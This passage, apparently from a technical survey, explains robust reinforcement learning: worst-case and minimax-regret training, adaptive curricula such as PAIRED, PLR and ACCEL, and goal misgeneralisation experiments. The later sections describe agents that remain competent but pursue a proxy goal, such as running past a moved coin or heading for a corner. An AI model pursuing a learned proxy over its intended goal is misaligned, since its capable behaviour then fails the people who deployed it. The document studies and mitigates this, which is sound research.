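DiAMetR trains such a series. The first policy trains on the original tasks. For each later policy, a second program searches within a set distance of the original task distribution for the distribution on which that policy does worst, and the policy trains on the result. The permitted distance increases from one policy to the next. If the shift only makes some training tasks more common, the program changes their weights. For tasks outside the training set, it uses a model that has learned to generate reward functions or dynamics from a short code, as variBAD's decoder does. In a search task for a simulated four-legged robot, the model placed more goals outside the training area as the permitted distance grew.

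At test time, DiAMetR treats each policy as an arm of a slot machine. It uses Thompson sampling to pick a policy, runs it for several episodes in one new task, records the return and picks again for the next task. Over 250 tasks, it increasingly uses whichever policy has worked best. Thompson sampling suits choosing a policy better than it suits the ten presses on the panel, because here the agent has time to learn and the information comes from the returns themselves.

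Ajay and colleagues tested DiAMetR in four simulated environments: the search with the four-legged robot, navigation in wind, and two tasks in which a robot arm finds or pushes an object. They compared it with RL², variBAD and HyperX, a method for tasks that are hard to explore. To make the comparison fair, they let these methods continue training on the same number of test tasks as DiAMetR used. DiAMetR did as well or better on both the original and the shifted distributions. As the shift grew, its performance fell more slowly than theirs, so its lead increased.

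Choosing among the policies also worked better than using a fixed one prepared for a medium or large shift. As expected from the table, the policy for the largest shift did worse than necessary when the shift was small. These results come from simulations with controlled task shifts and four training runs per method. DiAMetR also assumes that the new distribution stays fixed while it chooses a policy, so it is much less useful for a robot that has to succeed in the first unfamiliar building it enters.

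## Training for the worst case instead of the average

A robot that gets one attempt in an unfamiliar building can't try several policies and keep the best. If its designers also don't know how common each kind of building is, they may prefer a policy that does acceptably well in all of them. To get one, they need to replace the average over tasks with a measure of the policy's worst results.

### Worst-case return, regret and CVaR

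The simplest such measure is the worst-case return, which is a policy's lowest expected return in any allowed task. Minimax regret instead selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, the one that attains

$$\min_\pi \max_M \left[V_M^* - V_M(\pi)\right].$$

The two specialists get returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) in tasks A and B, and the generalist gets (6, 6). The oracle return is 10 in both tasks, because each task has a specialist that reaches it.

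| Policy | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret | Worst-case return | Worst-case return after adding a hopeless task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist | 4 | 4 | **4** | **6** | 0 |

The generalist is best on both measures. If we add a task in which every policy returns 0, all three policies have a worst-case return of 0, so this measure no longer distinguishes them. Their largest regrets stay the same, because an oracle would also get 0 in the new task.

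Impossible tasks do more damage in training, where a program that picks tasks to minimise the agent's return will tend to choose them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes such a program building mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

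Regret is also biased towards tasks where there is a lot to lose, so the scale of a task's rewards still affects how much the task counts. If the rewards in B triple, the generalist's largest regret is 12 and specialist B's is 10, so specialist B becomes the best of the three.

The third measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks. With $\alpha$ at 100% it equals the ordinary average score, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the worst-case return. Suppose task A has a probability of 0.7. Specialist A then gets 0 in 30% of draws and 10 in the rest, so over the worst 75% it averages 6, the same as the generalist. Specialist A ranks first when $\alpha$ is above 75%, and the generalist ranks first when it is below.

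CVaR still depends on a task distribution, since in effect it allows an adversary to multiply the probability of any task by up to $1/\alpha$. If at least a fraction $\alpha$ of tasks are impossible, all policies also get the same CVaR. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, avoid this by sampling 10,000 solvable levels. They run the agent ten times on each level, select the worst fraction $\alpha$ of levels, and run it again on those before reporting the average success rate. Without the second run, levels where the agent was merely unlucky would make it look worse than it is.

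### The prior behind minimax regret

Minimax regret doesn't require a task distribution, but the policy it selects is usually the best one for some distribution. Let $p$ again be the probability of task A. Specialist A's average regret is $10(1-p)$, specialist B's is $10p$, and the generalist's is 4. The lowest of these is the Bayes regret, the average regret of the best policy for that prior. It is 1 at $p = 0.9$, 3 at $p = 0.7$, and 4, its maximum, for every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

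So 4 is both the smallest largest regret that any policy can achieve and the largest Bayes regret that any prior can force. The minimax theorem says that these two numbers are equal in general:

$$\min_\pi \max_M R_M(\pi) = \max_p \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\left[R_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $R_M(\pi)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in task $M$. A prior that attains the maximum on the right is called least favourable. The minimax regret policy is Bayes-optimal for such a prior, so choosing by minimax regret gives the same behaviour as believing that the odds are as unhelpful as possible. (The reverse doesn't hold. At $p = 0.4$ specialist B ties with the generalist on average regret, but its largest regret is still 10.)

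One half of the theorem holds without conditions, because a policy's regret in its worst task is at least its average regret under any prior. Equality holds if there are finitely many tasks and deterministic policies, and the agent can choose among those policies at random. The number of deterministic policies is finite if the horizon is finite and there are finitely many observations and actions.

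The random choice is essential. If the generalist returned only 4.5 in each task, its regret would be 5.5, while the Bayes regret would be at most 5 under any prior. Choosing between the specialists by a fair coin toss removes this difference, because the expected regret is then 5 in both tasks. Infinite families of tasks need further conditions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) mentions closed, convex and continuous sets of strategies as an example, and restricts its proofs to the finite case.

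Protecting against the worst prior means earning fewer points under other priors. If A has a probability of 0.9, the generalist earns 6 points, while specialist A would average 9.

The designer still has to decide which tasks to allow. Suppose the designer adds task C, in which specialist A returns 10 and the other two policies return 0. The generalist's largest regret is now 10, so the minimax regret policy never uses the generalist. It tosses a fair coin between the specialists, which gives an expected regret of 5 in all three tasks. Adding C changes the minimax regret policy however rarely C occurs in practice, whereas adding a task with a probability of one in a million would hardly affect an average.

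### PAIRED's two agents and teacher

A large family of levels has too many regrets to list in a table. Dennis and colleagues proposed unsupervised environment design (UED), in which the designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and a program repeatedly chooses their values during training. Domain randomisation is the special case in which these choices don't depend on the agent's progress.

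Their own method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use. The antagonist is a second agent, whose results indicate what was possible. The third network is a teacher that builds the levels. One round of training has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. As input it gets the whole maze so far, the number of the current step and a random vector that lets it vary its designs.
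2. The protagonist and antagonist each play several episodes in the maze. They see only the area in front of them, and each has a memory.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and antagonist to increase this estimate and the protagonist to reduce it.

The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Since the agents receive more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the teacher gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the teacher has to build a harder one.

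The researchers prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if it is at equilibrium with the other two agents and those two jointly respond to it as well as possible. But they acknowledge that training may not converge to an equilibrium. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist's skill. If the protagonist and antagonist both fail a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero even though the true regret is positive.

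Dennis and colleagues also show when a minimax regret policy is sure to succeed. Suppose the gap between the lowest successful return and the highest failing return is wider than the spread within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every task where success is possible. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap in every task, whereas failing a solvable task gives a regret of at least the gap. A minimax regret policy therefore can't fail a solvable task. In the T-shaped maze, for example, finding the exit gives a return of 7 or 3 and never finding it gives −10, so the agent that keeps walking into the left arm can't be following a minimax regret policy.

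In their main test, the researchers ran trained agents on human-designed mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a teacher that minimised return and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Placing blocks at random rarely produces long corridors, so agents trained that way had little practice following them.

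### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws levels from a random generator rather than a trained teacher, and stores the most useful ones. In each round it either draws a new level and scores it, or has the agent practise on a stored level. New levels with high scores replace stored levels with low scores.

The formula for picking a stored level, as Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give it, is

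$$P_i=(1-\tau)\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}+\tau\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}.$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates practice on the top ranks. For three levels with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0$, the probabilities are about 55%, 27% and 18%. The second term, with weight $\tau$, favours levels that the agent hasn't seen in a long time. Here $c$ is the number of levels the program has picked so far, and $C_i$ is the value of $c$ when it last picked level $i$. Revisiting old levels keeps their scores current.

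The original version of PLR trains the agent on both new and stored levels, while robust PLR trains it only on stored levels and uses new ones just to measure scores. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) states that robust PLR provably leads to a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

ACCEL adds a third source of levels. It makes small random edits, such as moving an object, to high-scoring levels, then scores the results and stores the good ones. This lets it build complicated levels that a random generator would almost never produce in one go. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version that started only from single rooms with one object and single-step instructions. An agent trained on the edited levels did about as well on the paper's hand-designed tests as agents trained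 from varied random levels.

PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret from the agent's own forecasts. During training, an agent typically learns a value function $\hat V(o_t)$ that predicts the rest of its return from its current observation. One estimate, called MaxMC, compares these forecasts with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever obtained in the level:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(R_{\max}-\hat V(o_t)\right).$$

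The other, positive value loss (PVL), is

$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\max(\hat A_t,0),$$

where $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better things went after step $t$ than the agent had forecast. Disappointments count as zero.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Both estimates can give high scores to the wrong levels. Rutherford and colleagues tested them in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates to a goal using distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn. PVL did a little better but was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent's forecasts are poor because it sees so little of its surroundings.

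They replaced the regret estimate with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance that the agent reaches the goal and so has a success to learn from. The second is how much its success rate can still rise. The product is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for those it solves half the time. Tzannetos and others had earlier derived the formula for two simple learning settings, where choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step. The formula is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. GRPO has a similar effect because it relies on prompts with mixed results.

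Their method, Sampling for Learnability, by default tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 rounds, half the training levels come from this set and half are random. Then it builds a new set. The method beat domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in all four environments they tested. It needs many extra trial runs, which are quick in a fast simulator but might not be elsewhere.

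Learnability depends only on whether the agent succeeds, so partial progress does not count. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that this matters in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the route. Only a small fraction of random mazes of this kind require the agent to use the key. Sampling for Learnability did poorly in their tests, and PLR with either of the usual regret estimates did extremely poorly.

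Their alternative, called maximised negative advantage, scores levels by how far the agent falls short of its own forecasts. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze. It picks up the key, its forecast rises to 0.9, and then it gets lost and ends with a return of 0. If the maze has no randomness and the forecasts are right, a better policy could repeat the route to the key and expect 0.9 from there, so the regret is at least 0.4. The score compares the highest forecast over stretches of an episode with how each stretch turned out. Overoptimistic forecasts could give impossible levels high scores, so the method sets the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved.

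This score made PLR the best of the existing methods in the key mazes. Mead and colleagues then combined it with a trained teacher that builds each maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. The teacher is easier to train because it gets feedback throughout the episode instead of once at the end. This combination did better still, especially when the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 cells. But training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and they compared methods by number of updates rather than time.

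Another remedy is to add information to PVL. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict what the agent will observe next, and adds that network's prediction error to the score. It also favours levels where practice seems to make other levels easier. After the same number of updates, its agent's average success rate on unseen mazes was 22% higher in relative terms than that of ACCEL's agent, though training took 6% longer.

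Even an accurate score describes the agent as it was before its latest update. Wen and colleagues use a second model to predict which tasks the agent will do badly on. They prove a bound on this model's error that includes a term proportional to the agent's learning rate, and collecting more results doesn't shrink that term. They therefore train the model on successive batches to predict how hard each task will be after the next update, which made its difficulty estimates more reliable.

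### Training that stalls

A teacher that measures regret perfectly can still choose useless levels. Beukman and colleagues give the example of a teacher that can choose either ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, or T-mazes, where the agent has to guess the right arm. The reward in a T-maze is 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. The best policy there is to toss a coin, which gives an average return of 0. The oracle return is 1, so regret can't fall below 1, while regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. The teacher therefore chooses only T-mazes, and the agent stops improving even though it may be unable to solve any ordinary maze.

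Such an agent has minimax regret. The criterion depends only on the largest regret, so an agent that solves every ordinary maze can score the same as one that solves none.

In a test with 64 levers, the teacher could either show the agent the right lever or hide which one it was, and rewards and penalties were ten times as large when it was hidden. Guessing at random then earns about −9.7 points on average, while an oracle that knows the right lever earns 10, so the regret is about 19.7. Pulling a wrong lever when the right one is shown has a regret of 2. Robust PLR, which used exact regrets in this experiment, trained its agent almost entirely on tasks where the right lever was hidden. The agent then failed at the easier task of pulling the right lever when it was shown.

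The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose, ReMiDi, works through the levels in rounds:

1. Train the agent and a teacher on the regret objective as usual.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history that can arise in the levels this teacher chose.
3. Start a new teacher that can choose only from the remaining levels, and train the agent's behaviour after other histories.
4. Repeat, ideally until some teacher has chosen every level.

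At equilibrium, each round keeps the largest regret as low as possible and either lowers the largest regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In the lever test, ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as any agent could when the right lever was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible. In a second test, the teacher could assign simulated robots either to walk despite disturbances or to guess an arbitrary hidden action for high stakes. The table shows the robots' average return after training when they walked without disturbances.

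| Robot | Robust PLR | Teacher that minimises return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | **257** |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | **321** |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | **193** |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | **344** |

The researchers designed these tests to produce regret that no agent could remove. They note that this hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common. ReMiDi also has to know which histories are possible in which levels, which may be impractical in larger environments.

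Learnability doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that has to guess between two arms succeeds half the time no matter how long it trains, so such levels keep the highest possible learnability of 0.25.

### When the teacher changes the odds

A teacher can also mislead an agent about facts the agent can't observe. Jiang and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to see in advance. Icy roads are difficult, so a teacher selects them often. The car learns that ice is common, so it drives slowly even in fine weather.

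In the T-shaped maze, training for the worst case can lower the average return. If the exit is on the left 80% of the time, trying left first gives an average return of 6.2. A teacher that places the exit to maximise regret eventually puts it in each arm half the time, and the agent learns to toss a coin. Its average return is then 5, whatever the true odds. A designer who doesn't know the odds might accept the lower return, but one who knows them would be ignoring useful information by training this way.

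Jiang and colleagues work out when such a change in the odds matters. After a history $\tau$, the value of a policy is proportional to

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings that the teacher controls. If the history leaves only one possible $\theta$, changing $P(\theta)$ doesn't affect which action is best, provided the teacher never sets its probability to zero. The layout of a maze that the agent can see is therefore safe for a teacher to vary. The change is harmful only when the agent has to act before it can find out the hidden fact, or when finding out costs too much.

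One remedy is to draw the hidden facts at their true rates and let the teacher choose everything else. This works well if the hidden fact affects only the final reward, as when the agent has to pick one of two answers. But an agent trained to drive this way would rarely encounter ice and might not learn to drive on it.

Their method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose which situations the agent practises without changing the odds that the agent learns. The teacher can still choose an icy road. At each step, the program uses the true odds and everything the car has observed so far to draw a possible state of the world. It then resets the simulator to that state, applies the car's action, and trains the car on the resulting reward and next state. If the car has observed no sign of ice, the road is dry in most of these states, so the car learns to drive at normal speed. After a skid, the road is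 icy in most of them.

At equilibrium, the policy is Bayes-optimal under the true distribution after every history that occurs in training. In two test environments, SAMPLR learned robust policies where robust PLR failed. But it needs a simulator that can return to any state, as well as the true odds of the hidden facts or a good estimate of them. So it can't help a designer who turned to minimax regret because those odds were unknown.

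### A fixed list of tasks

Designers who have only a short list of tasks can apply the same ideas without a level generator. Corrado and colleagues, whose method gives more practice to tasks that are far from a target return, start from the aim of minimising the largest gap. For task $i$ the gap $g_i$ is the target return minus the current return, or zero once the agent reaches the target. If the target is the oracle return, the gap is the regret. As in the minimax theorem, they replace the worst task by the worst distribution over tasks:

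$$\min_\pi\max_i g_i(\pi)=\min_\pi\max_q\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}\left[g_i(\pi)\right].$$

Taken literally, the inner maximum puts all the training on one task at a time. Practice would then jump between tasks, and the program would have little recent data on the others. The researchers therefore penalise distributions that are far from uniform, which leads to

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

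With gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1 and $\eta=2$, the three tasks get about 9%, 24% and 67% of the practice. A larger $\eta$ gives the worst task an even larger share. The program rescales each gap to lie between 0 and 1, so a task doesn't get more practice just because its rewards are larger.

They prove that the largest gap, averaged over training, comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. They assume that the agent's learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed policy on any sequence of task distributions.

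In a set of six simulated robots, their method was the only one that learned to control both of the hardest, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. It spent 40% to 70% of its practice on the ant for the first 50 million steps. The other methods spent roughly 30% on the ant for most of training and made no progress on it. A competing method that practised only the hardest unsolved tasks did badly because it abruptly dropped each task once it counted as solved. The agent then forgot the task and had to relearn it.

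Corrado and colleagues also tested sampling all tasks equally while giving the worst ones more weight in the updates. This has the same objective but was less efficient, probably because giving a task more weight doesn't give the agent more experience of it. In all these experiments the agent receives a label identifying its task, so it doesn't have to guess at hidden facts.

### Comparison with domain randomisation

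Adaptive teachers don't reliably beat random sampling. In JaxNav with several robots, Rutherford and colleagues found that no existing method outperformed domain randomisation, although their own method did. On Meta-World's 50 robot-arm tasks, Corrado and colleagues found that a version of PLR's scoring did no better than uniform sampling, because it favoured tasks where the agent's predictions were least accurate, which tended to be the easier tasks.

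The advantage can be very large when random sampling seldom produces a useful task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues combined random buildings with random instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Most combinations were impossible, for example because the building contained no ball. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned to solve almost nothing. Those trained with Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better. Their average results over all sampled problems were about equal, but ACCEL agents generally did better on the worst ones. Part of this advantage over domain randomisation would probably disappear if the instructions mentioned only objects in the building, because more of the random problems would then be solvable.

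Adaptive methods also take more computation per update, so comparing methods after equal numbers of updates can favour them. At least in the mazes of Cho and colleagues, choosing the levels was worth the extra time. Their method took 13.8 hours to make 10,000 updates, while domain randomisation took 5.8 hours. Their agent still had a higher success rate after 10,000 updates than the domain randomisation agent had after 20,000, which took 12.4 hours.

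Mitsides and colleagues use a language model as the teacher, which writes new levels as computer programs for Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. The teacher starts from a level chosen partly for its learnability, which the agent can solve fairly often, and gets a report of what the agent can do. The agent's average return in the game was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative, and it won some late fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. The researchers reserved 20% of the practice for the original game so that the agent never trained only on levels the teacher had written.

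## Rare tasks and agents that learn the wrong goal

Adaptive teachers help most when useful tasks are rare. Even an easy task can be useful if it is rare, because it may be the only kind in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing some other goal lead to different behaviour. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level in training, an agent can get the same nearly perfect score by running right as by looking for the coin. The difference shows only in levels where the coin is somewhere else.

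### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent learning the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

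Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were maximising a different reward, the proxy goal, which matched the intended one in training. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its skills to reach much worse states. The reward function was correct, but the agent scores poorly on it once the coin moves.

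One test distinguishes the two kinds of failure by comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing a goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old position, and 7% to a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed.

Seeing low rewards doesn't necessarily correct such an agent. Google DeepMind (2022) describes one that was supposed to visit spheres in the right order but had learned to follow another agent. When that other agent led it through the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

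A test score can also hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will collect some coins by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same benefit by spreading the coin's positions evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, after which their agent could find coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region at the upper right corner, and the agent kept using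 the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

### Which proxy the agent learns

When two goals fit the training tasks equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape.

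Repeating the same training with another random seed could change this preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, after training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They concluded that the agents detected the object through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The distribution of tasks was the same for every seed, so it can't have determined the goal on its own.

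Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regularity in agents' choices. They trained 108 agents in mazes to find either one object or two in succession, with each goal defined by shape and colour. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. When they gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted, for about 90% of new pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. Shape influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem result suggested.

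The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change the agents' final preferences. Two agents can therefore learn different goals from the same tasks in the same proportions.

### Levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, leave aside which proxy an agent will learn and ask which training objectives make the failure possible. Their analysis starts with a true goal, a proxy goal and two kinds of level:

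- In a non-separating level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Practice there can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible.
- In a separating level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal, where $C$ is a number the analyst picks.

For example, a mouse meant to fetch cheese may instead have learned to go to the top left corner. A maze is separating if the mouse can reach the cheese and the cheese is outside that corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-separating, and so is any maze where the cheese is walled off, because then every policy earns nothing.

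Separating levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. The shift is worrying when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### Why a high average isn't enough

With unlimited training, any positive $\alpha$ would be enough. The agent sees the whole level, so a policy with the highest possible average return must also do well in the separating levels. Real training stops short of that average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shortfall that still counts as success, with returns scaled between 0 and 1.

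Their first theorem says that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and still counts as near-optimal in training. The proof constructs it. In separating levels the policy follows a version of the proxy that does badly on the true goal, and elsewhere it follows the proxy in any optimal way. It loses nothing in non-separating levels and at most 1 in separating ones, so

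$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\ge J^*_{\text{train}}-\alpha, \qquad J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})< J^*_{\text{deploy}}-\beta C,$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable score under each distribution.

Take $\alpha=0.001$, $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and suppose that the best return in every maze is 1.

| Policy | Training score | Deployment score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
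| Always goes to the corner | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the cheese everywhere, slightly too slowly | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Finds the cheese, but gets lost in one maze in 500 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1 |

All three policies count as near-optimal in training, and the one that ignores the cheese has the highest average reward. Choosing a policy by that average would select an agent that gets no reward in deployment.

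The theorem shows only that this can happen. Training might still find one of the other two policies, depending on the kinds of preference that Brown and Young measured. The proxy policy also stops being near-optimal once separating levels are common enough. If it loses more than $C$ in each of them, it loses more than $\alpha C$ on average, so its average loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha C\ge\varepsilon$. In the example, that happens once $\alpha$ exceeds 1%.

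### Why low regret everywhere is enough

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which scores a policy by its regret in its worst level. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore satisfies

$$\max_M R_M(\pi)\le 0+\varepsilon .$$

The policy's average regret can't exceed its largest regret, so its score is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible under any deployment distribution over the allowed levels. This bound doesn't depend on the share $\alpha$. In the table, the policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in every separating maze, so it fails the test even if separating mazes make up only a millionth of training.

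The proof does not use the proxy goal, and the guarantee covers every shift within the allowed levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every distribution is near-optimal for minimax regret. If the teacher finds levels whose regret is only within $\delta$ of the maximum, the bound on the shortfall rises to $\varepsilon+\delta$.

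However, limiting the error to 0.01 is much stricter here than in the first theorem. The last policy in the table pursues the right goal and fails in only one maze in 500, but its largest regret is 1, the same as for the policy that ignores the cheese. So part of the contrast between the theorems comes from assuming that training can make an agent close to optimal in every level, which is far harder than making it close to optimal on average.

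The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see which level it is in, because the bound gains an extra term: the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment. In the earlier example of training that stalls on T-mazes, this term is 1 for an agent deployed in ordinary mazes. That is more than the agent could lose there, so the bound is uninformative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement similar to ReMiDi.

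### Three grid worlds

To see what happens with real training, the researchers built three mazes of 13 × 13 cells with randomly placed walls:

- **Cheese in the Corner** is the example above. The reward is for the cheese, and the proxy is the top left corner.
- In **Cheese on a Dish**, the cheese and a dish lie in the same cell in non-separating levels and usually apart in separating ones. Reaching either ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a reward.
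- In **Keys and Chests**, the mouse collects keys and uses each to open a chest, and only chests earn a reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

They varied the share of separating levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 separating levels. The fixed distribution was ordinary domain randomisation. The alternatives were robust PLR, which replays stored levels with high regret, and ACCEL, which also makes edited copies of them. They ran both alternatives with two measures of regret. One used the exact best return, which a program computed for each maze, and the other used the highest return seen so far in that level.

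| World | Share of separating levels that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well in non-separating levels. In separating levels, they earned more of the proxy's reward as their true return fell. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than simply become incompetent.

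In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation failed at a share of 1% even though the agent trained on roughly 15,600 separating mazes. Training lasted 200 million steps, with a new maze every 128 steps in each parallel run, which gives about 1.6 million mazes in total. CoinRun needed a share of only 2%, so the necessary share varies from one environment to another.

Part of that variation comes from how easily the agent can detect the proxy. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. With a single copy, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares of separating levels. Extra copies made domain randomisation considerably less robust but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

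In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods stayed robust when separating levels made up 1% of those generated, and some did so at even lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share, down to one separating level in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the teachers picked separating levels more often than the generator produced them, which is how the second theorem suggests they would succeed. Maps of success by cheese position show that some agents still missed the cheese in certain places.

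The regret-based methods took about twice as long per run, because they need extra attempts to measure regret. Training domain randomisation for longer didn't close the gap in Cheese on a Dish. At a share of 0.1% it slowly learned the right goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Teachers that minimised the agent's return again favoured impossible levels. In Cheese in the Corner, these made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training distributions, and the agents did poorly even in non-separating levels.

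### When the regret estimate hides the rare levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. An agent can open at most three chests, whether the maze has ten or only three. With ten, it comes across some by luck, so the highest return seen is a fair guide to what is possible. With three, an agent that is busy collecting keys may never do well, so the highest return seen can be well below what is possible.

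Suppose the agent could earn nearly 3 points in such a level, but it has never earned more than 1 and now averages 1. Its true regret is almost 2, but its estimated regret is 0, so the teacher discards the levels that would correct the agent. This problem affected ACCEL more than robust PLR, apparently because ACCEL also fills its store with edited copies of the levels that the estimate ranks too highly.

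The error persists because an agent that never practises in levels that separate the two goals won't achieve the high return that would reveal its regret there. A better estimate of regret could correct this. Mead and colleagues found one that works well in mazes with keys and locked doors, but their experiments measured whether agents could solve hard mazes, not which of two goals they had learned.

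### What the guarantee assumes

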